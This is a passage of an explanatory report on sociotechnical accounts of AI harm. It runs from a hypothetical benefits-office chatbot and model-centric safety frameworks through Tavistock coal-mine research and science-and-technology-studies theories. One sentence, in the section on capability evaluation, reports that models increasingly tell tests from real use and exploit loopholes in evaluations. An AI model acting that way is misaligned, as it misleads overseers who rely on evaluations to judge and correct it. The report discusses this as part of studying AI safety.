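# Sociotechnical accounts of AI harm and the dispute over model-centric safety

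## What it means to call AI harm sociotechnical

A sociotechnical account of AI harm traces the harm to the interaction between a model, the people who use it and the institutions around them. Researchers in AI ethics, safety engineering and science and technology studies (the social-science field that studies how technology and society shape each other) have developed such accounts, largely because they find model-centric safety too narrow. Model-centric safety is the practice of locating safety mainly in the model's properties, and testing and fixing it there. The disagreement affects what companies test before a release, who has legal duties, and who is held responsible when someone is hurt.

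### Models, systems and the people around them

A model is the trained artefact that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from any product or use. An AI system is a model together with its interface, tools, filters, data feeds and settings, and is what the public usually encounters. In an example from the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, a general-purpose model becomes a chatbot once someone adds content filters and a user interface. Usage varies. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" for a trained model, perhaps with filters, that is ready to go into a product, which is closer to what other writers call the model.

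A sociotechnical system includes the AI system and the people and institutions that build it, use it and live with its effects, along with their rules and incentives. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), a reading list from an American research institute, mentions bureaucracy, human labour, social conventions and power among the forces that determine how a technology performs in use.

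In this report, the developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between a "provider" and a "deployer". A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A public office that commissions a chatbot and puts its own name on it could be both.

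A benchmark is a standard test on a fixed set of tasks, usually with a score. It is one form of capability evaluation, which is any test of a model's or AI system's outputs under fixed inputs, without real users. Alignment is the tendency of a model or system to use its abilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. This definition does not specify whose intentions count. In a benefits office, they could be those of the manager who wants a shorter queue or the claimant who wants the correct payment.

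### One office, three changes

Suppose a city benefits office buys a chatbot to help with claims for housing support. Advisers from local charities sit with claimants and type in their circumstances. The chatbot asks follow-up questions and drafts a finding, and a caseworker reads the whole file before any refusal goes out. Before buying the chatbot, the office checked its score on a benchmark, where it got 970 of 1,000 written cases right. The office receives 2,000 claims a week. If the score carries over, about 60 drafts a week are wrong. Suppose 40 of those refuse people who qualify. The caseworkers catch nearly all of them, so the errors take up some staff time but do little other harm.

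In another version of this case, only the staff rules change. A backlog builds up, and the manager tells caseworkers to send out draft refusals unread. The model, its 97% benchmark score and the advisers are unchanged, but forty households a week now lose money they are entitled to, and they get it back only if they appeal.

In another version of the case, the old rule is back and only the users are different. Claimants now use the chatbot at home, without an adviser. A woman whose grandson sleeps at her flat four nights a week types that she lives alone, because she thinks the question is about whose name is on the lease. An adviser would have asked about her grandson. The chatbot applies the rules correctly to what she typed and drafts a refusal of the larger allowance. The caseworker finds nothing in the file that contradicts the draft and signs it. The benchmark would count this as a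 right answer, because each of its 1,000 cases includes all the relevant facts.

In the final case, the advisers are back and only the model changes. The supplier installs a new version that scores slightly better overall but gives the savings limit as 10,000 instead of the correct 16,000. Advisers believe it and tell people with savings of 12,000 not to apply. The caseworkers can't catch the error because they check refusals, and these people never apply. A single test question about the savings limit would have exposed the fault before anyone used the new version.

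### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who calls AI harm sociotechnical may mean that harm depends on context as well as on the model (the causal claim), that model tests alone cannot establish safety (the epistemic claim), or that effort should move away from the model (the practical claim). People often argue for one of these claims but conclude another.

The causal claim is the easiest to accept. Weidinger and colleagues say that human and systemic factors "co-determine" the risk of harm. In the office, changing the staff rules while keeping the same model raised the harm from almost nothing to forty households a week. If H(M, C) is the expected harm from model M in context C, the causal claim is that, for at least some models, H changes when C changes and M does not. The model also matters, since H changes with M too, as the savings limit showed.

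The causal claim does not by itself imply that model tests cannot establish safety. A test of M could be enough if it showed that H(M, C) stays acceptably low in every context where anyone might plausibly use the model. A chatbot that can only recite the office's opening hours passes easily, because it will never refuse a claim, whatever the manager tells the staff. Developers of advanced models use the same reasoning for much graver harms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes an "inability" argument, in which tests show that a model lacks the capability for some severe harm and the developer concludes that the harm cannot come about through it. Someone who relies on that argument can accept the causal claim in full and still reject the epistemic claim for the harm in question.

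Such a guarantee is hard to get for a model that can do many things, and it gets harder as models improve. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. For ordinary harms, the guarantee was never really possible. Any model that can draft a benefits decision can draft a wrong one, and the office using it decides what happens next. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare work on the most advanced models with older engineering practice. Engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced models is typically "upstream", which means it examines properties such as a tendency to produce harmful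 content, without a particular application in view. The upstream tester does not know which office will buy the chatbot or what rules that office sets for its staff.

Weidinger and colleagues therefore call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient", and add evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a test may also misjudge M itself, regardless of who uses it or where.

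The practical claim needs another premise, about how much an extra hour of work achieves at each point. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argues that a well-aligned model can still do harm in an institution with bad incentives or weak oversight, and that governance should broaden its attention from safe models to safe "ecosystems". Broadening attention need not mean giving models less of it. It may if money and staff are short, but that would have to be shown. A person can agree that no benchmark proves the chatbot safe and still want the next hour spent on the model, because the supplier can correct the savings limit once for every office that bought the product, whereas each office would have to train its own advisers to distrust it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* takes roughly this position, arguing that some interventions belong at the model and others at the system or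 in its surroundings, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. It answers AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, but even they do not think red teaming or alignment useless.

### What model-centric safety consists of

Shah and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's approach to this work. For deliberate misuse, staff begin with threat modelling, which means working out who might use the model to do severe harm and by what steps. They then write tasks that stand in for the abilities such a person would need and score the model on them. A score below a threshold supports the inability argument, that the model lacks the dangerous ability. If the model has the ability, the developer adds safeguards, including safety training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, limits on access, and security against theft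 of the model. A red team then tries to break the safeguards. Because a real attacker may put in far more effort, the red team gets advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work.

Other companies have tied release decisions to similar thresholds. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy similarly matched capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put the protections in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI. Twelve companies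 published or updated frameworks of this general type in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Most of the people who do this work are at the companies that train the models. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before deployment. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as medical and financial uses, persuasion or misinformation.

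Strauss and colleagues attribute much of the gap to commercial incentives. Their own figure of 6% for universities suggests that incentives don't fully explain it, and they also note that outside researchers can seldom get data on how people use deployed systems. The percentages are rough because the team found papers on these subjects by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, and because published papers are a poor guide to what companies study in private. Still, the gap would remain even if the percentages were off by a few points.

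Researchers on the model side also think that factors beyond the model matter. Shah and colleagues call technical solutions "only half of the picture" and want governance to supply the rest. They also treat monitoring and access limits as essential, and these belong to the AI system rather than the model. Their paper leaves out what they call structural risks, where no single person or system is at fault, because such risks often need new norms or institutions that a developer is badly placed to create. Anthropic's first Risk Report under the 2026 version of its policy considers the capabilities of its AI systems together with the measures for containing them. Weidinger and colleagues, who wrote one of the standard statements of the sociotechnical view, work at Google DeepMind, as do Shah and colleagues.

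The two sides disagree mostly about how much weight to give technical approaches and which harms to address first. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first International AI Safety Report from a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, objects to the "dominance" of technology-centred approaches. Such approaches can dominate a field even if their proponents accept that the rest of it exists. Shah and colleagues consider only harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity. Forty households wrongly refused each week fall far below that threshold, so a safety programme with that scope could succeed completely without helping any of them.

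### Where harm starts and where to stop it

Collections of real incidents might seem to settle where the effort should go. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed children or credibly threatened to. They assigned each incident one primary failure:

| Primary failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
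| Human, organisational or contextual failure in deployment | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour or technical failure | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

By this count, the model is the main cause in about one case in seven. That is good evidence for the causal claim, but the exact shares are less certain. Jiao and colleagues recorded the failure closest to the harm, and deployment is usually closer to the harm than training is. Coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, and the team treats these findings as provisional. News reports also favour sudden and shocking events over slow ones.

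Different coding rules can put the same event in different categories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, assigns each incident to the layer where harm first occurred, and classifies a wrong output that harmed the person it concerned as a capability issue. A coder using that rule would attribute the forty refusals to the chatbot, while one following Jiao and colleagues could reasonably attribute them to the manager who stopped the checks.

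The best place to stop a harm may not be where it starts. In Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, school students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues class the case as malicious use, but they place the decisive control in what the image generator will produce, because the girls in the pictures never used the app. At a school in the Baltimore area in 2025, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. This case counts as a technical failure. The model's error was ordinary, but it became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before an armed response, and fixing that was the institution's responsibility. With any AI harm, we therefore need to ask separately where it arises and where it can best be stopped.

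## How the idea moved from coal mines to machine learning

The idea of a sociotechnical system comes from research on British coal mines around 1950 by the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, which psychiatrists and social scientists had founded in London in 1946. Eric Trist, a founding member, studied the mines with Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute as a field researcher. Coal was then Britain's main source of power, and the newly nationalised industry was in trouble. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that output had not kept pace with mechanisation, miners were leaving for factory jobs, disputes were frequent and absence averaged 20%.

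### What mechanisation changed

Miners once worked coal by hand in small groups. Each group did the whole job, set targets to suit the age and stamina of its members, and largely supervised itself, since no foreman could watch men scattered underground. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy" in their 1951 paper. According to *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (Walker, Stanton and colleagues, 2008), they had interviewed twenty miners at length, along with managers and trainers.

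Mechanisation brought the longwall method, in which about forty men worked one long coal face in a cycle of three shifts. Some men cut under the coal with electric machines, and others drilled it and broke it up with explosives. On the next shift, fillers shovelled the coal onto a conveyor and propped up the roof. Pullers then moved the conveyor and supports forward, and stonemen extended the tunnels. Each man had one task and nobody at the face was responsible for the whole cycle, so coordination passed to supervisors.

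This brought factory organisation underground, and Trist and Bamforth thought it fitted badly. A factory can keep its surroundings steady while the work moves along, but in a mine a broken roof or a fault in the floor holds up one task and delays the next shift.

Bamforth then went back to the Yorkshire colliery where he used to work and found that men in a new seam, the Haighmoor, had formed groups that swapped jobs and shifts and needed little supervision. They told the researchers that they had adapted the habits of the hand-working days to the new equipment. Absence was low, accidents were few and output was high. But the Haighmoor used shorter faces, which better roof control had made possible, so the layout of the mine had changed along with the organisation of the men. The regional board of the National Coal Board said that such groups could never run a standard longwall. According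 to Trist, it also feared losing control over the workforce. It stopped the research and objected to any mention of the Haighmoor in the 1951 paper, which is about what had gone wrong on conventional longwalls.

### The same longwall, organised in two ways

In Durham, the researchers found evidence against the board's view: groups were already running standard longwalls in the way it had ruled out. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. One was organised conventionally, while the other used a "composite" system in which the miners shared one pay packet equally and rotated among tasks and shifts by their own rules.

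| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Face workers | 38 | 41 |
| Groups with separate pay | 14 | 1 |
| Working time spent outside the cycle's own tasks | 32% | under 1% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

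Much of the difference came from "made work", the researchers' term for work that one group created for another. On the conventional face, management paid cutters by the yard and fillers by the ton, so a cutter lost nothing if he left coal that a filler then had to dig out. Fillers left an average of 11% of the coal behind, and the pullers had to clear it before they could start their own job. The pullers didn't object, because they got extra pay for it. Side tasks took up 32% of the time, and 25 percentage points of that was made work. Supervisors spent their days haggling over a price list with 170 items, compared with seven on the composite face.

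The raw output figures overstate the gap. The composite face had thicker coal and a better haulage system, and once the researchers allowed for this, its advantage fell from about half to about a fifth. They studied only one face of each kind, and claimed to have established the direction of the effect, "if not the magnitude". Pay and the division of labour both differed, so this comparison can't separate their effects. A second comparison helps a little, because it involved two neighbouring composite faces with the same equipment and pay agreement. On one of them, the men mostly kept to a single task and place. The face with more rotation consistently extracted 2 to 3% more of the available coal. When the work grew heavier, one-day absences doubled on the face with less rotation and hardly changed on the other.

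None of this persuaded the Coal Board, which received a report in 1958. It did not dispute the results, but it was closing pits and negotiating a national pay agreement, and did not want to disrupt either. Group working still lasted longer in the mines than this suggests. Allsop and Wray, in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working*, argue that miners kept a good deal of autonomy through several changes of pay system and machinery, and lost it when full automation arrived with surveillance built in.

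### Joint optimisation

Trist and his colleagues concluded from the mines that an organisation should design its technology and social arrangements together, because performance depends on how well the two fit. This principle is called joint optimisation. Walker and colleagues add the stronger claim that optimising one side alone, usually the technical side, tends to produce unplanned interactions that damage the whole.

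The Durham figures show how that could happen. The composite face had an estimated potential of 5.6 tons per man per shift and achieved 5.3. Suppose a new machine raises the potential to 6.2 tons, but the manager brings back fourteen separate groups to run it, and the face reaches only 78% of its potential. Output falls to 4.8 tons, although an engineer who tested the machine by itself would have recorded an improvement of more than 10%.

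That example is hypothetical, and the coal research supports the stronger claim only indirectly. In Durham the machines stayed the same while the organisation varied. This is good evidence that the same technology can work well or badly depending on the people around it, as the benefits office's chatbot did when the staff rules changed. Showing that better machines had made things worse would have required comparable figures from before and after mechanisation, but Trist reports only that output had risen less than mechanisation should have allowed.

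From 1959, Trist and the Australian psychologist Fred Emery generalised the idea. They took from biology the concept of an open system, which keeps itself steady while exchanging material with its surroundings, as a living body does. A firm takes in materials and labour and sends out goods, and its technology limits how it can adjust when supplies or demand change. An analyst therefore has to study the whole firm and its environment, not just the work group. In 1965 Emery and Trist also argued that large organisations become part of one another's environment and make it less predictable.

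Emery wanted to reserve the word "sociotechnical" for organisations whose output depends directly on equipment and materials. He distinguished these from "regulative" institutions, which deal with norms, power or the social structure itself. His definition would presumably have excluded criminal courts, which later became a standard example of a sociotechnical system in writing about AI.

### Mumford and the office computer

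Enid Mumford, a British social scientist, took the approach from factories into offices. In the 1970s she mostly worked with junior clerical staff whose employers were bringing in computers for invoicing, stock control and sales accounts. *The story of socio-technical design* (Mumford, 2006) describes how these staff helped design the new systems and reorganised their own work around them. Where possible, the staff chose a design group from among themselves, and a committee of senior managers oversaw the group.

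Mumford's method called for participation because designers were to give human needs the same weight as technical ones, and she thought employees should decide what those needs were. She also relied on nine design principles that Albert Cherns, an associate of the Tavistock, set out in 1976. One was to specify no more than is essential, which meant giving a group clear objectives and letting it work out the method. Another was to deal with errors as close as possible to where they arise. A third was to send information first to the people who can act on it, so a team would see figures on its efficiency before its managers did.

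Many employers had reason to agree, because they knew little about computers and worried that staff would reject the new systems or that the unions would resist them. Some unions, in France and the United States, often saw job redesign as a way to get more work out of people. By the end of the 1970s there were projects across Western Europe and North America, and Volvo had built a car plant at Kalmar in Sweden without a moving assembly line. Few of the projects lasted, and Volvo closed Kalmar in 1992. Mumford blames the harsher economy of the 1980s and 1990s, when firms turned to cost cutting and lean production, and managers' long-standing belief that bureaucracy was safer.

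Mumford's design groups included people who would work with the computer but not others it affected, such as customers who received wrong invoices. This limit mattered later.

### From the workforce to the public

In Norway, researchers had begun to treat the design of computer systems as a matter of bargaining power. A group at the Norwegian Computing Centre under Kristen Nygaard taught trade unions about technology so that the unions could negotiate over it. The researchers assumed that workers and managers might want different things from a computer, and they set out to strengthen the workers' side. Their work contributed to what became known as participatory design, a tradition within human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers.

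Information systems researchers were moving in a similar direction. In 1980 the American computer scientist Rob Kling reviewed social studies of computing and distinguished analysts who assume an organisation has shared goals from those who expect its groups to compete. TheoryHub's *Socio-Technical Theory* credits his review with encouraging a move away from technical determinism, roughly the view that technology shapes society and not the other way round. Kling wanted researchers to consider the potential harm of new technology as well as its benefits. Some later writers gave the social side priority. *A Brief Introduction to Sociotechnical Systems* argues that ethics tends to become an afterthought when a social system merely exists alongside a technical one, so the social system should guide the whole.

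Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied these concerns to unfair treatment. Their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems* sorted bias by its source. Pre-existing bias enters from society, through the attitudes of designers or the institutions they work in. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine. Early airline booking systems could fit only a few flights on a screen, and travel agents mostly booked from the first screen, so airlines whose flights the ranking rule put on later screens lost a lot of business. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from what the designers expected. A cash machine that depends on written instructions works well until a bank installs it in a neighbourhood where many people can't read. The claimant who misread the chatbot's question about living alone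 had the same problem.

The people at a disadvantage in these examples are mostly outside the organisation that runs the system, which became the usual case in the debate over algorithmic fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher-risk. The company behind the score replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Computer scientists soon proved that an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. Much of the later research looked for better definitions of fairness. In 2019 Selbst and colleagues objected that fairness is "sociotechnical", meaning that it depends on the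 surrounding institution as well as the formula.

By the time the word "sociotechnical" reached machine learning, the people it was meant to help had changed. The Tavistock researchers were consultants, and Personnel Today traces the consultancy industry's way of working back to their "action research", in which researchers take part in the change they study. They wanted workplaces to be both productive and humane, and they needed a manager's permission to go in. They knew about power because resistance from those who held it had ended several of their projects. Trist reports that the Coal Board feared autonomous groups and that Indian mill owners declined to copy a successful experiment because they would have had to share control. He also suspected unconscious envy of the innovators, an explanation in keeping with the institute's roots in psychoanalysis. But he treated power mainly as an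 obstacle to a reform that could benefit everyone. For a defendant whom the court wrongly labels high risk, the court's power is a large part of the problem, and making the court more efficient and its staff happier may not help him.

### A label without a method?

As the word spread, its meaning got looser. Walker and colleagues complain that it appears throughout ergonomics papers without a clear meaning and risks becoming a buzzword. Coiera, in *Putting the technical back into socio-technical systems research*, accepts that the sociotechnical approach explains well why many information systems perform badly or go unused. But he argues that it should also help people build better systems, which requires a formal design language that turns findings about work into specifications.

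Walker and colleagues cite three reviews, covering 58, 134 and 17 studies, in which the great majority of outcomes were positive. But the reviewers pointed out that researchers seldom published their failures, so the results don't settle the matter. With so few failures on record, it is hard to tell which part of a redesign helped. Walker and colleagues suggest that this may be "the whole point", since a system can reach the same result by many routes. That is a weak defence, because a manager who can't tell which changes matter has little to go on when a project fails.

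The better reply is that the original tradition had a method. Walker, Stanton and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical theory and NEC system design*, insist that the term is "much more than merely a buzzword" and derive design advice for military networks from three principles: responsible autonomy, adaptability and meaningful tasks. Cherns's list is more specific, and Mumford's design groups applied similar ideas in real offices. This answers the charge against the Tavistock approach fairly well. It is a weaker defence of those who now apply the word to AI, because the old principles are about how to arrange work for the people who do it. They would help the caseworkers in the benefits office, who need the time and authority to overrule a draft, but they offer no way to estimate how many claimants the chatbot will wrongly refuse or to give those claimants a say. AI researchers have had to develop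 other methods for both.

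## How designed objects carry social arrangements

The Tavistock researchers mostly took the machinery as given and asked how people should organise their work around it. From about 1980, scholars in science and technology studies asked why machines are designed as they are and who benefits from the design. Writers on AI have borrowed heavily from these scholars' theories, for example to describe abstraction traps, the errors people make when they define a problem formally and leave out the social context that determines whether the solution works.

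### Bridges and tomato harvesters

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1980) accepted that social forces shape technology but argued that the details of the hardware matter too. By "politics" he meant arrangements of power and authority among people. His position differs both from the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts, and from the view that only the society around a machine matters.

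Winner argued that the design of an object can settle a question that a community might have settled differently, such as who gets to use a beach. Other technologies seem to need a particular kind of authority whatever their design. His clearest example was the atom bomb, which he thought only a rigid chain of command could control. He also described a weaker link, in which a technology suits a social arrangement without requiring it. Supporters of solar power, for example, said it suited local democracy.

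Winner's best-known example concerns Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's road and park building from the 1920s. Moses put about 200 low bridges over his parkways on Long Island. Some had only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Drawing on Robert Caro's 1974 biography, Winner wrote that Moses chose this height to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, away from places like Jones Beach.

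Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester that picked a whole row in one pass, and bred harder, less tasty tomatoes to survive it. The machine saved five to seven dollars a ton, but it cost more than $50,000, so only large farms could use it profitably. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, although production rose. By the late 1970s, the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner thought decades of research favouring large farms had produced this result without anyone plotting it, and critics of who controls AI research now make similar arguments. The machine was probably not the only cause of these changes, since in 1964 the United States also ended a scheme that had supplied growers with Mexican labour.

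The bridges story is less well supported. Joerges (1999) found in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* that the claim about Moses's intentions rested on two interviews, one with a planner who spoke to Caro almost half a century after the event. American parkways generally banned buses and lorries anyway, and people could reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. City Journal's *A Bridge Too Far* mentions a 1937 timetable listing several daily buses from Flushing, Queens, to Jones Beach.

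Later measurements partly support Caro. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, the planning historian Thomas Campanella compared 20 original bridges on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the period and found that Moses's were substantially lower. This undercuts Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing unusual, but it doesn't establish a motive. The historian Kenneth Jackson says the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design attributed their height to cost.

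Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper replied to Joerges in the same journal issue. They called the bridges story an urban legend that would survive any correction, and argued that nobody could settle what Moses intended or what the bridges did, because artefacts have an "essential ambivalence". Joerges answered in *Scams Cannot be Busted* that he had never offered a final version of the story, and that people dealing with real bridges usually need an account they can act on. James (2015), writing on a mailing list for historians of computing, recalls that some readers thought Woolgar and Cooper had given up on the research question, while others valued their point that scholars seldom find conclusive evidence. The first group has the better case, because the timetable and the measurements are evidence about what the bridges did, even if Moses's motives remain uncertain.

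Most of Winner's argument survives, because it rarely depends on intent. Buildings with steps at every entrance shut out wheelchair users whether or not an architect meant them to. Joerges's wider objection is more serious. He thinks an object's power lies in the rules about who may use it, and only rarely in its shape. On Long Island, the ban on buses would have kept them out whatever the height of the bridges. Officials could have lifted the ban quickly, but they would then have had to rebuild the bridges to let buses through. Winner's most defensible claim is that equipment and investment keep a choice in place long after people could have changed a rule.

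*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) applies Winner's argument to inputs that people alter to fool a model. A protester might use one to avoid face recognition, and an outside investigator might use one to learn how a company's model works. Security researchers usually treat these attacks as faults to fix. Making the model more robust obstructs both the protester and the investigator, but a robustness test measures only the improvement. Winner's theory predicts that some technical gains will shift power in this way, from the people a system is used on to the people who run it. If police could identify just as many protesters with the weaker model, for example by tracing their phones, that would count against the theory in this case.

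### Designs that assume a user

Designers also have to guess who will use an object and what those people can do. The French sociologist Madeleine Akrich called the guesses built into a design a "script". Her chapter in *Shaping Technology/Building Society* (Bijker and Law, 1992) describes a solar lighting kit that a French government agency promoted for use in poorer countries. It had a solar panel, a battery and a fluorescent lamp. The designers wanted a kit that nobody could break, so they chose non-standard plugs and sealed batteries, and left out a separate switch, where people might tamper with the circuit. They kept the wires short to avoid losing power.

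In Africa, installers found that the wires did not suit rooms of different sizes and were hard to lengthen. Shops outside the capital did not stock the right batteries or tubes. The contractor forbade owners to call a local electrician, who might connect the panel the wrong way round, and promised to visit twice a year instead. Each design decision had made sense to the designers, because their clients were the donor agency and the governments receiving the kits. Akrich had heard the designers describe the kit before she left Paris, but it had not occurred to her that the plugs would matter.

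In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) suggests finding the assumptions built into a device by imagining what people would have to do without it. In winter, someone has to keep shutting the door of a public building. The owners can try to train every visitor, hire a porter or fit a mechanical closer. Latour calls handing over the task "delegation". Visitors then have to adapt to the closer. One with a strong spring slams the door, so people have to know to keep their distance. A hydraulic one closes it gently but draws its energy from whoever pushes the door, which makes the door too heavy for small children and some old people. Users can also refuse the part that a designer gives them. Latour describes telling his mechanics to disconnect a sensor that kept his car from starting unless he wore a seat belt.

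Some American courts treated risk scores in much the same way. In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin reported that judges and other legal staff often ignored the scores, criticised them openly or gamed them. Christin relied more on theories of organisations than on Akrich, but her findings fit Akrich's account, because the designers had assumed that officials would consult the scores and give them weight, and many did not.

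Akrich's approach predicts harm where users lack something the design assumes they have, or have to do a task that someone else used to do. The benefits office's benchmark could not show that claimants would misread the question about living alone, because whoever wrote the test cases had already done the adviser's job. To test the prediction, a developer could give the same system to people with and without an adviser. If both groups got equally good results, the missing adviser would not explain the harm.

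### One object, several meanings

While Akrich starts with the designer's idea of the user, Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, start with the groups that argue over what an object is for. In their main example, the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, athletic young men admired the machine because it was fast and took nerve to ride, while many women and older men considered it dangerous. Pinch and Bijker call this "interpretive flexibility". They argue that historians should not explain the later low-wheeled bicycle by saying that it worked better, because the groups disagreed about what working well meant.

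An argument of this kind reaches "closure" when the groups stop disagreeing. The air-filled tyre, introduced in 1888, was meant to reduce vibration, but sporting cyclists found it ugly and did not mind being shaken. They changed their minds when riders using it began winning races. The tyre now solved a different problem, speed, so both groups could accept it.

Selbst and colleagues use this theory to argue that fairness in machine learning has no meaning independent of the groups who argue about it. In the dispute over the COMPAS score, for example, ProPublica and the company behind the score applied different standards of fairness. The theory therefore predicts that a model can pass one group's preferred test while another group still has reason to call it harmful, and that the more influential groups will often choose the official test. If groups with opposed interests looked at the same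 results and kept settling on the same measure without anyone imposing it, that would count against the theory.

The facts still limit which interpretations can prevail. Racers would not have accepted the tyre if it had been slow, and no amount of argument could have made COMPAS meet both standards at once. Winner argued in a 1993 paper that researchers who follow the groups in a dispute can easily miss people who never had a say in it, and may lose interest in the technology's effects on people once the dispute is over. Defendants, for example, seldom help to choose the risk scores that affect them every day.

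### Plans and categories

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, studied an early AI help system for a photocopier in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Its designers assumed that people using a photocopier follow a plan, so they built the system to infer which step a user had reached. Suchman filmed pairs of beginners talking to each other as they made copies. The system could detect a button press or an open cover, but not their conversation or confusion. When an instruction reappeared, the beginners could not always tell whether to repeat the step for the next page or whether they had made a mistake.

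Suchman concluded that a plan helps people think about what they will do but does not control what they do. A canoeist may study the rapids and choose a route, but once in the water has to respond to the current. She calls this "situated action". In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), she examined the American military's use of machine learning to analyse drone footage. A model might identify a vehicle correctly every time, but a test of object recognition cannot establish whether the people in it are a lawful target, because that depends on who they are and what they are doing.

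Suchman's account predicts that systems will fail when the outcome depends on circumstances their designers did not represent. This is less of a limit than it was in 1987, because current models can interpret speech and images and ask questions. A chatbot that asked the claimant whether anyone else ever slept at her flat would have avoided the wrongful refusal. Suchman's argument would matter much less for testing if scores on prepared cases reliably predicted results with real people in many different places.

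Even a system that correctly interprets a situation has to put it into some category. *Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, examines how categories affect people. Under apartheid, South African officials assigned everyone to a racial group, which determined where they could live and whom they could marry. The officials relied partly on appearance and reputation, and sometimes put members of one family in different groups. Bowker and Star use "torque" for the strain on people whose lives do not fit their assigned category.

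*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) found a similar mismatch in commercial services that label faces. The services correctly labelled 98.3% of the cisgender women in the sample but did worse with transgender people. They were wrong about every non-binary person because they offered only the labels male and female, and a benchmark with the same two labels could not have revealed this, however many faces it contained. Bowker and Star's theory predicts that the harm will be greater when more depends on the label, such as entry to a building. The theory would have little to explain if people could easily correct the label or if nobody acted on it.

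### Can these theories say what to build?

A standing and partly correct objection to all of these theories is that they explain failures after the fact and rarely help an engineer decide what to build. Akrich can describe both users who follow the script and users who reject it, so neither outcome tests her theory unless someone writes down the script beforehand. Winner was not trying to make predictions. He told Joerges, "My point is not explanatory, it is about political choices." Bijker and Law acknowledge a trade-off between following the details of a case and building a general model.

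Sometimes, though, engineers know what to build, and the question is why nobody builds it. In October 1989, an earthquake brought down part of the Nimitz Highway in Oakland, California. Engineers already knew that its concrete pillars lacked spiral reinforcement and had worried that it might collapse. According to Bijker and Law, the authorities had postponed strengthening it for lack of money, which reflected political decisions about taxes and spending. This explanation also came after the fact, but it points to a remedy that a better structural test would not have revealed.

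The theories can also be useful before anything goes wrong. Winner argued that people have the most freedom to shape a technology when they first introduce it. A developer can then list what the design requires of its users and which people its categories leave out, and check the list with the people concerned. For the lighting kit, someone could have measured a few rooms and asked a shopkeeper about batteries. Developers have applied some of this advice. In 2020, Google's image-recognition service stopped labelling people in photographs as men or women, with Google saying that appearance does not reveal gender.

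Such a check can find problems but cannot show which solution is best. Standard plugs would have let owners repair the lighting kit, but would also have made it easier to ruin the panel by connecting it the wrong way. Akrich's study shows that the designers protected the panel by preventing owners from repairing the kit. To judge whether that was a mistake, one would need to know how many panels owners would have damaged with standard plugs and how much it would have cost to replace them.

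## What is lost when fairness and safety are turned into formulas

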